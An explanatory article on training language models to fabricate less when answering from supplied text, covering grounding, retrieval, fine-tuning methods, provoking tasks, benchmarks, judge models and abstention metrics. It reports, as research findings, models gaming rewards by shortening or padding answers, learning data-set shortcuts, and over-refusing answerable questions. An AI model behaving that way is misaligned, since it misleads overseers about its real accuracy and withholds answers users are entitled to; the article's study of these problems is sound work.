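# Fine-tuning language models to fabricate less when they answer from a text

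## Grounded answers, fabrication and fine-tuning

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. People often use one to answer questions about a particular text, such as a contract, a medical record or a page of search results. Fine-tuning against fabrication means training the model further so that its answers include fewer details that are not in the text. Suppose the text is a notice that reads, "The branch library closes on 3 March for roof repairs. The work will take six weeks." A reader asks why the library is closing. "For roof repairs" is a grounded answer. "For roof repairs, after a winter storm damaged the tiles" is ungrounded, because the storm and the damaged tiles are not in the notice.

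The *context* is the text that the model receives with the question. A response is *grounded* when the context supports every factual claim in it, so one unsupported clause makes a response ungrounded even if the rest is accurate. The clause about the storm is a *fabrication* because the model presents it as coming from the context, which does not support it. Readers easily miss such additions because nothing in the writing marks them and the rest of the answer is usually fluent and mostly correct. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists dates, figures and causal links as typical additions.

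A storm may really have damaged the roof, in which case the clause would be true but still a fabrication. *Faithfulness* is agreement with the context and *factuality* is agreement with the world, and a response can have one without the other. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a context that dates Google's founding to 2001. The correct answer, 1998, would be unfaithful to that context, while 2001 would be faithful but wrong. Which answer is better depends on the use. A lawyer asking about a contract wants its terms as written, even if some are odd.

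Much of the literature calls all of these errors *hallucination*, but definitions differ. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), uses "intrinsic" hallucination for output inconsistent with the input context and "extrinsic" for output inconsistent with the training data, and it separates both from factuality. Some widely cited surveys count factual error as a kind of hallucination. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) warns that comparing results across such benchmarks partly means comparing definitions. In its simplest sense, the *hallucination rate* is the share of responses with at least one ungrounded claim.

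If the reader asks what the repairs will cost, the model should reply that the notice does not give the cost. This is called *abstention*. Abstaining when the context does contain the answer is *over-refusal*. A model that abstained on every question would have a hallucination rate of zero but would be useless, so a fall in the rate means little without a count of correct answers. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sets a somewhat looser ideal, in which the model may also use what it learned in training. The model should answer correctly when the context and that knowledge together suffice, and otherwise abstain or ask for more information.

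### Why the right text is not enough

In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), software finds the context automatically. Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and turned each into a vector, a list of numbers that a program can compare with other such lists. A retriever turned the question into a vector too and picked the passages that matched it best. A second network, the generator, then wrote the answer from the question and these passages. Human evaluators compared 452 pairs of quiz questions written by the systems with and without retrieval. They judged the question written with retrieval more factual in 42.7% of pairs, and the one written without it in 7.1%.

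The generator receives the retrieved text as additional input. The text shifts the probabilities of the next words without ruling any word out, and what the model learned in training still affects the answer. On one set of questions, Lewis and colleagues' system answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer. Its generator could also complete the title of a Hemingway novel from its first words without any passage. They count this as an advantage, and it is one for open questions. But the same ability lets a model add details, such as a storm, that are missing from the text it is supposed to answer from.

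Other failures come from the retrieved passages. They may be on the right subject but lack the needed fact, they may contradict one another, or the fact may sit in the middle of a long context, where models tend to overlook it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of retrieval systems, lists these causes and cites legal research tools with hallucination rates of up to 33%. Better retrieval would solve only part of the problem. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) assumes a retriever that always returns relevant and accurate references, and still treats hallucination as a problem to solve.

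Joren and colleagues separated questions whose context was sufficient to answer them from questions whose context was not. The models they tested gave wrong answers in both groups, and with insufficient context they tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained. The models also abstained less often overall when they were given retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, Gemini 1.5 Pro on 100% and 18.6%, and GPT-4o on 34.4% and 31.2%. Some of that fall is intended, since retrieval makes more questions answerable. Joren and colleagues suspect that the mere presence of related text also raises a model's confidence.

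Those models date from 2024, but newer ones still fabricate. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) found hallucinations in 12 of 40 answers that ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM gave about a set of documents. In one, ChatGPT presented a possible TikTok ban as an American response to Chinese policy, a claim absent from the cited source. Forty answers is a small sample. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) ran a much larger test on 35 models with public weights, including trap questions about things or details that were not in the documents. With a context of about 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), the best model invented an answer to 1.19% of the trap questions. At 200,000 tokens, every model that could take a context that long invented answers to more than 10% of them. Roig generated the documents from templates, and users do not ask only trap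 questions, so these rates do not measure how often models fabricate in everyday use.

In one set of runs at the shortest length, GLM 4.5 Air and Qwen3 235B-A22B had similar overall accuracy, about 92% and 89%, but GLM 4.5 Air fabricated on 5.7% of the traps and Qwen3 235B-A22B on 22.8%. Being good at finding facts in a document evidently does not stop a model from inventing them, which is a reason to train models directly not to fabricate.

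### What the training methods change

The output of a model depends on its *weights*, billions of numbers that fix the probability of each next token given everything before it. *Supervised fine-tuning* adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to reproduce given target answers. For prompts $x$ with targets $y$, it maximises

$$\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}),$$

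where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$ and $y_t$ is the token at position $t$. Someone has to provide the targets, and the model sees no examples of what to avoid. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, obtained theirs by sampling ten answers to each prompt from the model itself and keeping the one with the highest share of supported claims.

Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed *low-rank adaptation*, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. The method adds the product $BA$ of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix $W_0$, and training changes only $A$ and $B$. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the size found in GPT-3, has about 151 million entries, while $A$ and $B$ at rank 4 have about 98,000 in total. $B$ starts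 at zero, so training begins from the original model. LoRA restricts which numbers are trained but doesn't depend on the training objective, so it can be combined with any of the objectives described here.

Prefix-tuning changes none of the model's weights. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, trained a short string of vectors that the model reads as if they were extra words in the prompt. Because these "virtual tokens" need not correspond to real words, ordinary gradient methods can adjust them. The method trained about 0.1% as many numbers as full fine-tuning. It performed comparably when data were plentiful and better on topics that had not come up in training. Hu and colleagues found it hard to optimise, and the prefix takes up room that the context could use.

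*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better ($y_c$) and one worse ($y_r$). It minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed copy of the model from before this training, $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ governs how strongly the method resists departures from the copy. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. A pair can carry an unintended lesson, however. Factual answers tend to be shorter, because they leave the unsupported statements out, and a model can learn shortness from them instead of accuracy. Chen and colleagues therefore admitted only pairs of nearly equal length.

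In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers during training and receives a score, the *reward*, for each. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) samples several answers to one prompt and compares them with each other. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the right answer more probable and the wrong ones less so, with a cap on how much any single update can gain by shifting those probabilities. If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns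 nothing from the group. Tasks on which the model always or never fabricates are therefore useless for this kind of training.

Any of these methods can damage abilities that nobody meant to touch. The usual measure of drift from the original model is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

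The divergence is zero when both models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities move further apart. If the original gives two possible answers a probability of 0.5 each and training moves them to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.37 with natural logarithms. Reinforcement learning commonly maximises the reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence, as *Only Say What You Know* (2026) sets out. The penalty depends only on the size of a change, so it limits good changes as much as bad ones, and the choice of $\beta$ is a compromise.

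### The cost of checking

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every sampled answer, and no simple rule can compute one for a long answer about a long document. In *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks*, Jones, Palangi and colleagues (2023) imagine a meeting summary that contains the invented term "fixed liability response". A rule-based checker would have to identify this phrase, among hundreds, as worth checking and then determine whether the transcript supports it. People can do that slowly, but they too struggle to keep a long text in mind while evaluating a summary of it. A *judge model*, a second language model that decides whether a response is grounded, is faster but also makes mistakes. Jones and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge for their final tests but considered it too expensive to call during training.

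VeriScore, a program that splits an answer into claims and looks for evidence on each, originally took about two minutes per answer, according to Chen and colleagues. At that speed, scoring one training step with eight answers to each of 64 questions would take about seventeen hours if the 512 answers were scored one after another. Chen and colleagues cut the time to less than five seconds per answer by running the work in parallel on a pool of servers. They checked claims against web search results rather than a supplied document, but checking answers against a long document requires the same claim-by-claim work.

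Engineering can shorten the wait for a score, but it doesn't make the score more accurate. An inaccurate score does more harm in training than in a one-off test, because the model learns whatever earns the reward. When Chen and colleagues rewarded only the share of supported claims, answers became shorter and less detailed. In another early experiment, a model asked to identify Leon Wildes gave a poor answer even though nearly every claim in it was true. It called him an immigration attorney, then listed correct facts about immigration law in general.

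A task with a quick and exact check avoids both the delay and the error. Jones and colleagues gave models a list of random names and asked for those that begin with a certain letter. Any name in the output that is not on the list is a fabrication, which a program can detect by comparing strings. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, used reading questions with answers of a few words and gave a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. This is a *rule-based reward*, computed by a fixed check without a human or judge model. The task must also be a *provoking task*, one on which models often fabricate, or training has little to correct.

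Picking names off a list is not useful in itself, so the method is worthwhile only if it produces *transfer*, a change in behaviour on tasks that were not part of the training. The procedure does not guarantee this. A model might learn a general habit of keeping to the context, or it might only get better at copying from lists and still fabricate on other tasks. Its score on the training task would look the same either way, so researchers have to test it on ordinary documents. They can use a slow and expensive judge for this because the test happens once and not at every training step.

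## How tasks that provoke fabrication are built

Jones and colleagues set two requirements for a training task. Models must fabricate on it often, and a program must be able to spot the fabrications with little work. Few tasks meet both. Summarizing long documents meets only the first. Spelling exercises take almost no work to check, but a model that misspells a word hasn't invented something and attributed it to a text.

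### The names retrieval task

In the name-list task that Jones and colleagues settled on, the prompt asks for the first five names on the list whose first name starts with a given letter, in the order in which they appear. If there are fewer than five, the model should return all of them. Here is a short invented list of the same kind:

> Dana Whitlock, Elias Moreno, Priya Nand, Esther Quill, Tom Okafor, Edwin Sparrow, Ruth Vance

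Suppose the letter is E. Only three names qualify, so the one correct output is "Elias Moreno, Esther Quill, Edwin Sparrow". A model that adds "Elena Vance" to reach four has fabricated a name. The program has to compare full names, because the surname Vance is on the list but Elena Vance is not. Jones and colleagues give a similar example, in which the list contains "Joe James" and the output contains "Elanor James".

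The real lists have 100 names, which Jones and colleagues combined at random from the 50,000 most common first and last names in the United States. The prompt always asks for five names, and the letter is a random choice among those with at least one name on the list. Letters have roughly four or five names on average, and rare letters have fewer, so the prompt often asks for more names than exist. This is probably one reason why models keep listing names after the real ones run out. Because the prompt never asks for a letter without any names, a model can learn from this task to stop early, but not to reply that the list has no matching names.

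The instructions specify order and full names so that only one output is correct and supervised fine-tuning can use it as the target. If the model could list the names in any order, many different outputs would be free of fabrication.

Jones and colleagues tried the task on 1,000 lists with two models from 2023, Vicuna 1.1 and Orca, each with 13 billion weights. Before any training on the task, both models gave exactly the right output less than 1% of the time and invented at least one name more than 83% of the time, even though the prompt described the model as a conservative system that uses only the provided context. Measuring both separates fabrication from other errors, since a response that skips Esther Quill, or puts Edwin Sparrow before her, is inexact but contains no invented names.

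Before the names task, Jones and colleagues tried two word puzzles. The models had to reverse the words of a sentence in one, and splice two sentences by alternating their words in the other, so that "The ferry left early" and "Snow covered every road" become "The Snow ferry covered left every early road". The models did badly on both puzzles, but their mistakes were not fabrications. When asked to splice, they often just wrote one sentence after the other. Every word of that output comes from the prompt, so training on the puzzle would correct a failure to follow instructions but would not reduce fabrication. Jones and colleagues tried no other tasks and think that better ones than the names task probably exist.

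### Contexts that lack the answer

In the names task, the context usually contains part of what the prompt asks for. Other designs, most of them built for testing rather than training, leave the answer out entirely. For SQuAD 2.0, a 2018 reading test, crowdworkers wrote questions that a paragraph does not answer but that resemble ones it does. For the library notice, such a question would be how long the main library will be closed. The notice mentions six weeks for the branch, so a careless reader might give that answer, but the correct response is to abstain. RGB, a 2024 news-based benchmark for retrieval systems, includes a "negative rejection" test in which none of the retrieved passages contains the answer and the model should reply that the information is insufficient.

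*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) makes questions unanswerable by changing the context but not the question. A language model rewrote passages from ten existing question sets to remove the evidence for the answer, adding sentences where needed to keep the passage coherent. In one example, the passage gives the shares of Dallas commuters who carpooled and who took public transport in 2015, and the question is which group was larger in 2009. The prompt includes an instruction to reply "unknown" when the context has no answer. All 18 models scored lower on the rewritten passages than on the originals, with drops of 13.6 to 68.4 percentage points. Phi-3-medium answered 75.8% of the original questions correctly, close to the best score of 80.1%, but recognised only 7.4% of the unanswerable ones.

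A design like this isolates one cause of fabrication, the failure to notice that a fact is missing, most cleanly when the same model gets the same question with and without the fact. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, PFaithBench, entirely from such pairs. Each question comes with a sufficient context and an insufficient one that differs only in the key information. To pass a pair, a model must answer from the sufficient context and abstain on the insufficient one, so a model that always answers or always abstains passes none.

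Most of the 39 models that Zhang and colleagues tested leaned towards answering. Gemma-4-31B answered 23% of the questions whose context lacked the answer, and abstained on 7.5% of those whose context contained it. Olmo-3-7B did better on the first measure, answering only 12.2% of the questions with insufficient context, but it abstained on 48.4% of those it could have answered from the text.

Qwen3.6-27B answered 27.9% of the questions with insufficient context in its normal mode and 56.6% in its "thinking" mode, in which it writes out a chain of reasoning before answering. Thinking raised the figure for ten of the twelve Qwen models that Zhang and colleagues ran in both modes. Ming and colleagues had found the opposite with 2024 models, which abstained more reliably when prompted to explain their reasoning. They had the models give a brief answer first and explain it afterwards, which may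 account for part of the difference.

Unlike most edited contexts, a passage retrieved by a real search may name the right person and subject but lack one fact needed for the answer. Joren and colleagues define a context as sufficient if some plausible answer to the question follows from the information in it. For example, a text that says only that Bob's mother was born in New York is insufficient for the question of where Bob was born. It becomes sufficient if it adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. "Ali lives in Paris" is likewise insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Contexts like these test specifically whether a model guesses the missing fact when it should abstain or ask for it.

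Existing test sets already contain many such contexts, so nobody has to write them. Joren and colleagues found that 55.4% of the contexts were insufficient in Musique, a set of questions that require the reader to combine two to four facts. The hard part is labelling them. A program that only searched the context for the known answer agreed with human labels on 80.9% of 115 difficult examples. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the definition and one worked example, agreed on 93%. This second method requires one call to a large model per context, made when the task is built rather than at every training step.

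Scoring the answers is also difficult, because a model can answer correctly even when the context doesn't support the answer. The models in Joren and colleagues' tests gave the right answer to between 35% and 62% of the questions with insufficient context. Some questions allowed only yes or no, so a guess was right half the time. For others, the model already knew the missing fact, such as which role an actress had played in a television series when the context only listed the actresses. A grader who compares answers with a key counts all these as successes. Zhang and colleagues count correct answers from an insufficient context separately and call them *leakage* of internal knowledge.

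### Contexts that contradict themselves or the world

A context can also support conflicting answers. For the "inconsistent" part of their benchmark, Ming and colleagues joined an original passage to an altered version that supports a different answer. In one example, the two versions give different names for the tiger in the novel *Life of Pi*. The prompt includes an instruction to reply "conflict" if the context contains conflicting information, so that is the only correct response. Three crowdworkers checked every item, and 1,500 items remained after a majority vote. The difficulty comes from combining the passages. Command R, for instance, answered 88% of the questions correctly from the altered passages alone and 81% from the originals alone. With both versions in the context, models of the Phi-3 series correctly replied "conflict" only 5.8% of the time on average, and those of the GPT-4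 series 89.35% of the time.

A model that picks one of the two names presents a disputed fact as settled. This error is close to fabrication, but the model has not invented anything, because one of the documents supports its answer. Training a model to notice conflicts may not stop it from adding details that no document contains.

In a *counterfactual context*, the text is internally consistent but contradicts what the model learned in training. Ming and colleagues took multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren and had a language model write several paragraphs of invented evidence for a wrong option, for example that wood is magnetic. The correct response is the option that the context supports. This design isolates the influence of memory. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the original questions correctly without any context, so it had learned the facts, but when the text was false, it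 gave the text's answer only 47.5% of the time. People who read a sample of the same contexts found the supported answer 95% of the time. *HalluLens* says the task is especially hard because developers mostly train models to be factually correct.

*Context-DPO* (2024) introduced another benchmark of this kind, ConFiQA, which starts from single facts made up of a subject, a relation and an object. For example, a program might take the fact that the capital of Australia is Canberra and replace Canberra with Perth. When the question asks for the capital of Australia, "Perth" is the faithful response and "Canberra" the *stubborn* one. A language model asked to write a passage about a false fact may ignore or contradict it, so *Context-DPO* generates a true passage first and swaps the name afterwards. Two further parts of ConFiQA require several steps of reasoning, with one false link in the chain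 or several. A question might ask which river flows through the capital of Australia. Si and colleagues used ConFiQA and the counterfactual part of *FaithEval* to test the models they had trained on reading questions.

PFaithBench also includes counterfactual contexts, which show how strongly memory affects a model's answers even when it correctly decides whether to answer. On ordinary single-step questions, Gemma-4-31B correctly chose whether to answer or abstain on both contexts of a pair for 77.8% of the questions, and for 75.3% its answer was also correct. With counterfactual contexts, the two figures were 69.7% and 34.8%. The most likely explanation is that the model found the relevant passage, decided to answer, and then gave the answer it remembered.

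### False premises and searches that cannot help

Some tasks use questions with false premises, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?" Any number would be a fabrication. The correct response is to reject the premise, for instance by saying that tigers give birth to cubs. These tasks isolate the tendency to accept whatever a question takes for granted. Roig's trap questions about things that do not occur in a document are similar, except that the document, rather than knowledge of the world, shows that the premise is false.

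In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) collected 1,188 questions for models that can search for their own context. Half of the questions are unanswerable. Some of these have false premises, some ask about things nobody can know yet, such as who won the 2030 World Cup, and others leave out something essential. For example, "What is the capital of Georgia?" could refer to the country or the American state, so the model should ask which one the user means or say that the question is ambiguous. Xie and colleagues matched the unanswerable questions with answerable ones of similar length and meaning. They paired an unanswerable question about tigers, for instance, with one about how many cubs a tiger gives birth to.

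A search for the winner of a football match that has not been played will return pages about football, but not the answer. The design therefore isolates the effect of related but useless text. Xie and colleagues ran nine models with and without search. Search raised average accuracy on answerable questions by about 13 percentage points and lowered the average rate of abstention on unanswerable ones by six or seven. Most of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The rate for the other eight fell by about 2.5 points on average, and Kimi-K2's did not fall at all. Abstention improved when the search results contained "negative evidence", text indicating that the question has no answer.

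A model can reject a premise or ask for clarification in many ways, so Xie and colleagues had to use a judge model, whose decisions agreed with human ones 84% of the time. That level of agreement is acceptable for a test but a weak basis for a reward. Ming and colleagues avoided the problem by requiring the exact words "unknown" and "conflict". When they also accepted other phrases that meant the same, the scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the unanswerable questions changed by less than one point.

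### What a failure on these tasks can mean

A model can fail a provoking task for reasons that have little to do with fabrication. On the names task, it may lose count or lose its place in the list, so the check for invented names matters more than the check for an exact match. Even the check for invented names can count a misspelling as a fabrication if it compares strings strictly, as when a model copies Esther Quill as "Ester Quill". In question answering, Joren and colleagues found cases where the context contained every necessary fact, but the model failed to combine them or got the arithmetic wrong. Training against fabrication would not obviously help with either problem.

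Testing each question with a pair of contexts makes it possible to measure how many failures come from misreading. Gemma-2-2B, a small model, was right about whether to answer or abstain in both contexts for 50.4% of the questions in PFaithBench, but its answer was also correct for only 28.5%. So for more than a fifth of the questions, the model answered when it should have but got the answer wrong. A single error rate would combine these cases with invented answers to unanswerable questions.

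A model can also succeed for the wrong reason. If all the answerable examples in a training set come from encyclopedia articles and all the unanswerable ones from news reports, a model can learn to abstain whenever it sees news. Zhang and colleagues found that training on mismatched sources did produce such shortcuts, with the model relying on features of the data set and not on whether the context was sufficient. Using the same question twice removes clues in the question but not in the context, since a passage rewritten by a language model may differ in style from an unaltered one. The names task avoids this problem because the same random procedure generates every list.

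Instructions can also reveal the expected answer. When Ming and colleagues added the instruction to reply "conflict" if the context contradicts itself to prompts with consistent contexts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 90% to 85% and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%. A training set of only contradictory contexts would presumably make this worse, because "conflict" would always be the right reply.

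A task may also stop provoking fabrication as models get stronger. The failure rates on the names task come from two 2023 models that could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. They are weak evidence about current models, for which a hundred names is a very short text. By 2024, contradictory contexts had nearly stopped provoking fabrication in the GPT-4 models. Missing answers have kept working longer, as the 2026 rates for Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B show. Size helps somewhat. Llama-3.1 answered 48.7% of the questions with insufficient context when it had 8 billion weights and 29.2% when it had 70 billion. A longer list or document would make an easy task hard again, and Roig's results at 200,000 tokens suggest that it would provoke fabrication. But length also makes facts harder to find, which makes it hard again to tell inventing from misreading.

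Another objection to counterfactual contexts is that they reward a model for repeating falsehoods. Ming and colleagues did tell the models to use only the information in the context, which is what a lawyer reading a contract would want. But a user of a search tool wants the truth, and a false page may be a hoax. A model trained on many such contexts could become more credulous in general. A response such as "The text says that wood is magnetic, but this is wrong" would serve both users. Ming and colleagues' scoring would accept it, because they count a response as correct if it mentions the supported answer. An exact-match reward of the kind that Si and colleagues used in training would not accept an answer that included the warning.

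## How fabrication is measured

Methods for scoring fabrication range from a string comparison, which takes a fraction of a second, to a person reading the whole document. The notice about the branch library, which closes on 3 March for six weeks of roof repairs, shows what each method misses.

### Strings, names and wording

String matching checks whether each item of the output appears in the context. It is exact on the name-list task but does much worse on prose. A word-by-word check would pass "The work will take 3 weeks" because every word occurs in the notice, although the figure is wrong. It would also flag "April" in "The branch should reopen in mid-April", although that sentence follows from the notice.

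A named-entity model picks out names, dates, places, drugs and similar items. Counting the entities in the output that do not occur in the context gives a rough measure of invention in long texts. The count would include an invented roofing firm but probably not the winter storm, which has no name, and it cannot detect a real name attached to the wrong event. Entity models also misread words. Jones and colleagues applied a medical one to clinical reports and found that it extracted "rib" from "prescribe", so a report could count as hallucinated because "rib" was not in the input. They therefore compared the number of unsupported entities before and after training rather than the share of reports that had none.

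An older method compares the output with a reference answer that a person wrote in advance. The usual scores, BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and short word sequences that the two share, and ignore the context. If the reference is "The branch closes on 3 March for six weeks", the output "The branch closes on 3 March for ten weeks" matches eight of its nine words and scores very well. "It shuts in early March and reopens about the middle of April" is a better answer but shares only "March" and "the". Invented content lowers the overlap on average because the reference does not contain it, so Jones and colleagues used the scores as an indirect check for fabrication. But the scores also fall when the output includes a supported detail that the reference omits.

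### Trained support-checkers

A support-checker is a model, usually much smaller than a chatbot, that estimates how likely it is that a text supports a claim. Tang, Laban and Durrett published a well-known one, MiniCheck, in 2024, along with LLM-AggreFact, a test made up of claims from earlier data sets, each labelled by people as supported or unsupported. Other developers train detectors on RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which annotators marked the unsupported words, so the detectors can learn to locate fabrications as well as detect them.

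Checkers of this kind are practical to run on large numbers of answers. But Jacovi, Wang and colleagues note in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) that existing ones either handle only short texts or cannot do the reasoning that some claims require. A simple example of such reasoning is working out that six weeks from 3 March is mid-April.

A detector's *precision* is the share of the answers it flags that really are ungrounded, and its *recall* is the share of ungrounded answers that it flags. Wizwand's *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++*, a web table of results on a later version of RAGTruth, lists scores from March 2026. The detector made by Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, flagged only ungrounded answers (100% precision) but missed almost three-quarters of them (26.9% recall). Lettuce, another detector, had 92.1% precision and 23.3% recall. RT4CHART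 did best on the two measures together, with 84.5% precision and 71.8% recall. The table is second-hand, so it is weak evidence about any single product. If the pattern is right, though, a training reward from most of these detectors would leave the bulk of the model's fabrications unpenalized.

### Judge models and human readers

A judge model can read free-form prose, follow inferences, and skip greetings and opinions that need no support. FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that Jacovi and colleagues at Google introduced in January 2025, uses judge models for all its scores. Each of its 1,719 prompts contains a document, a request such as a summary or an explanation, and an instruction to use only the document. If a judge finds one unsupported claim, the whole response counts as inaccurate.

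Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts for the judges on about 400 responses that people had already labelled. GPT-4o passed 94% of the ungrounded responses when asked only whether a response was accurate to the evidence, but 32% when told to go through the response sentence by sentence, quote the supporting excerpt for each and be very strict. Yet its overall agreement with the human labels fell from 85% to 81% under the stricter prompt, because it now flagged 17% of the grounded responses, up from 1%. Most responses in the sample were grounded, so a judge that passed everything would also have agreed with people about 85% of the time. High overall agreement therefore doesn't show that a judge can detect ungrounded responses.

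The second version of the benchmark kept the prompts but replaced the judges. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, compared candidate judges on 320 labelled responses, of which 68 were ungrounded, and chose GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The counts below are calculated from their reported precision and recall. The other three models in the table are the judges from the first version, with the original prompt wording.

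| Judge model | Ungrounded responses caught (of 68) | Grounded responses wrongly flagged (of 252) | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 | 71.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 | 75.9% |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 29 | 75.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19 | 54 | 67.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 | 3 | 80.9% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people most often, but missed 58 of the 68 ungrounded responses. Cheng and colleagues avoided choosing such a judge by using macro-F1, which scores a judge separately on grounded and ungrounded responses and averages the two. The judges they chose are still mediocre. GPT-5 missed a third of the ungrounded responses, and 69 of its 115 flags were false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 75 responses, close to the true total of 68, but only 33 of those were ungrounded.

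Judges can also disagree widely about the same model. In the first version of FACTS Grounding, o1-preview's responses to the public prompts scored 69.2% with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge and 50.1% with GPT-4o. Jacovi and colleagues also found that models rated their own outputs about 3% higher on average than those of other models. FACTS Grounding averages several judges' verdicts to reduce such biases, but averaging does not remove errors the judges share.

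All these figures are calculated as if the human labels were correct. Careful human reading is still the best way to check a long answer, but the reader has to look up every claim, and two readers may disagree about whether a notice that gives only a start date and a duration supports "mid-April". Studies often have several people label each item and take the majority view. This is expensive, so samples are small and the accuracy of the model judges is uncertain. GPT-5 was tested on only 68 ungrounded responses, so its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 78%.

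### Counting responses or claims

A hallucination rate per response depends on how much the model writes. If each claim is wrong with probability $q$, independently of the others, the share of responses with at least one error among $n$ claims is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If the chance $q$ that a claim is wrong is 2%, 33% of responses with 20 claims contain an error, compared with 18% of responses with 10 claims. A model that learned to make half as many claims would seem to have nearly halved its hallucination rate, although each claim would be as unreliable as before.

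Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A model that misreads one line of a table may get five claims wrong in the same response and none in the next. When errors cluster like this, length has a smaller effect than it does in the formula. In the extreme case where 2% of responses are entirely wrong and the rest have no errors, length has no effect.

The share of claims that are unsupported does not grow with length in this way, but a model can lower it by padding an answer with safe statements. This measure also gives a wrong drug dose the same weight as a wrong adjective. Comparing a model before and after training requires both rates and the average number of supported claims per response. If both rates fall while that number stays the same, shorter answers cannot explain the drop.

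### How judge errors hide progress

Suppose a judge flags a share $d$ of ungrounded responses and, by mistake, a share $f$ of grounded ones. If the true hallucination rate is $p$, the measured rate is

$$m = dp + f(1-p).$$

Suppose a judge flags 80% of responses that contain hallucinations and 10% of those that don't. If 10% of responses contain hallucinations, the judge flags 8% of all responses correctly and 9% wrongly, so the measured rate is 17%. If training halves the true rate to 5%, the measured rate falls only to 13.5%. Someone who saw only the measured rates would conclude that training had removed about a fifth of the hallucinations rather than half.

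The improvement is harder to detect with the FACTS judges. At the error rates implied by Cheng and colleagues' test, averaged over GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same halving would move the measured rate from 25.6% to 23.8%. Most of the benchmark's grounding scores have a 95% margin of a little over two points either way, so the improvement could be mistaken for noise in a single pair of scores. Comparing the two models' results on each prompt would help, because much of the noise comes from the choice of prompts.

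When $d$ and $f$ are known, one can calculate the true rate as $p=(m-f)/(d-f)$. But training may change these error rates. A model that learns to write in short, plain sentences close to the document's wording is easier to check, so the judge may raise fewer false alarms. In the example above, if $f$ dropped from 10% to 5% while the true rate stayed at 10%, the measured rate would fall from 17% to 12.5%, a bigger drop than halving the true rate produced. The only safeguard is to have people label a sample of responses from both the original model and the trained one.

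### Scoring abstention

A test that includes questions whose answers aren't in the text needs separate scores for answering and abstaining. For example, a test might have 150 questions, with answers in the text for only 100 of them.

| | Correct answer | Wrong or unsupported answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text contains the answer | 80 | 5 | 15 |
| Text lacks the answer | – | 20 | 30 |

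*Abstention precision* is the share of abstentions that were correct, here 30 of 45, or 67%. *Abstention recall* is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, 30 of 50, or 60%. The *over-refusal rate* is the share of answerable questions on which it abstained, 15 of 100, or 15%. The 20 answers in the lower row include any that happen to be true, because the text does not support them.

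Of the three measures, only abstention precision depends on the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. If the same model behaved the same way on 1,000 answerable questions and 50 unanswerable ones, it would abstain wrongly 150 times, and its precision would drop to 17%. Abstention precision is therefore a poor way to compare results from different tests.

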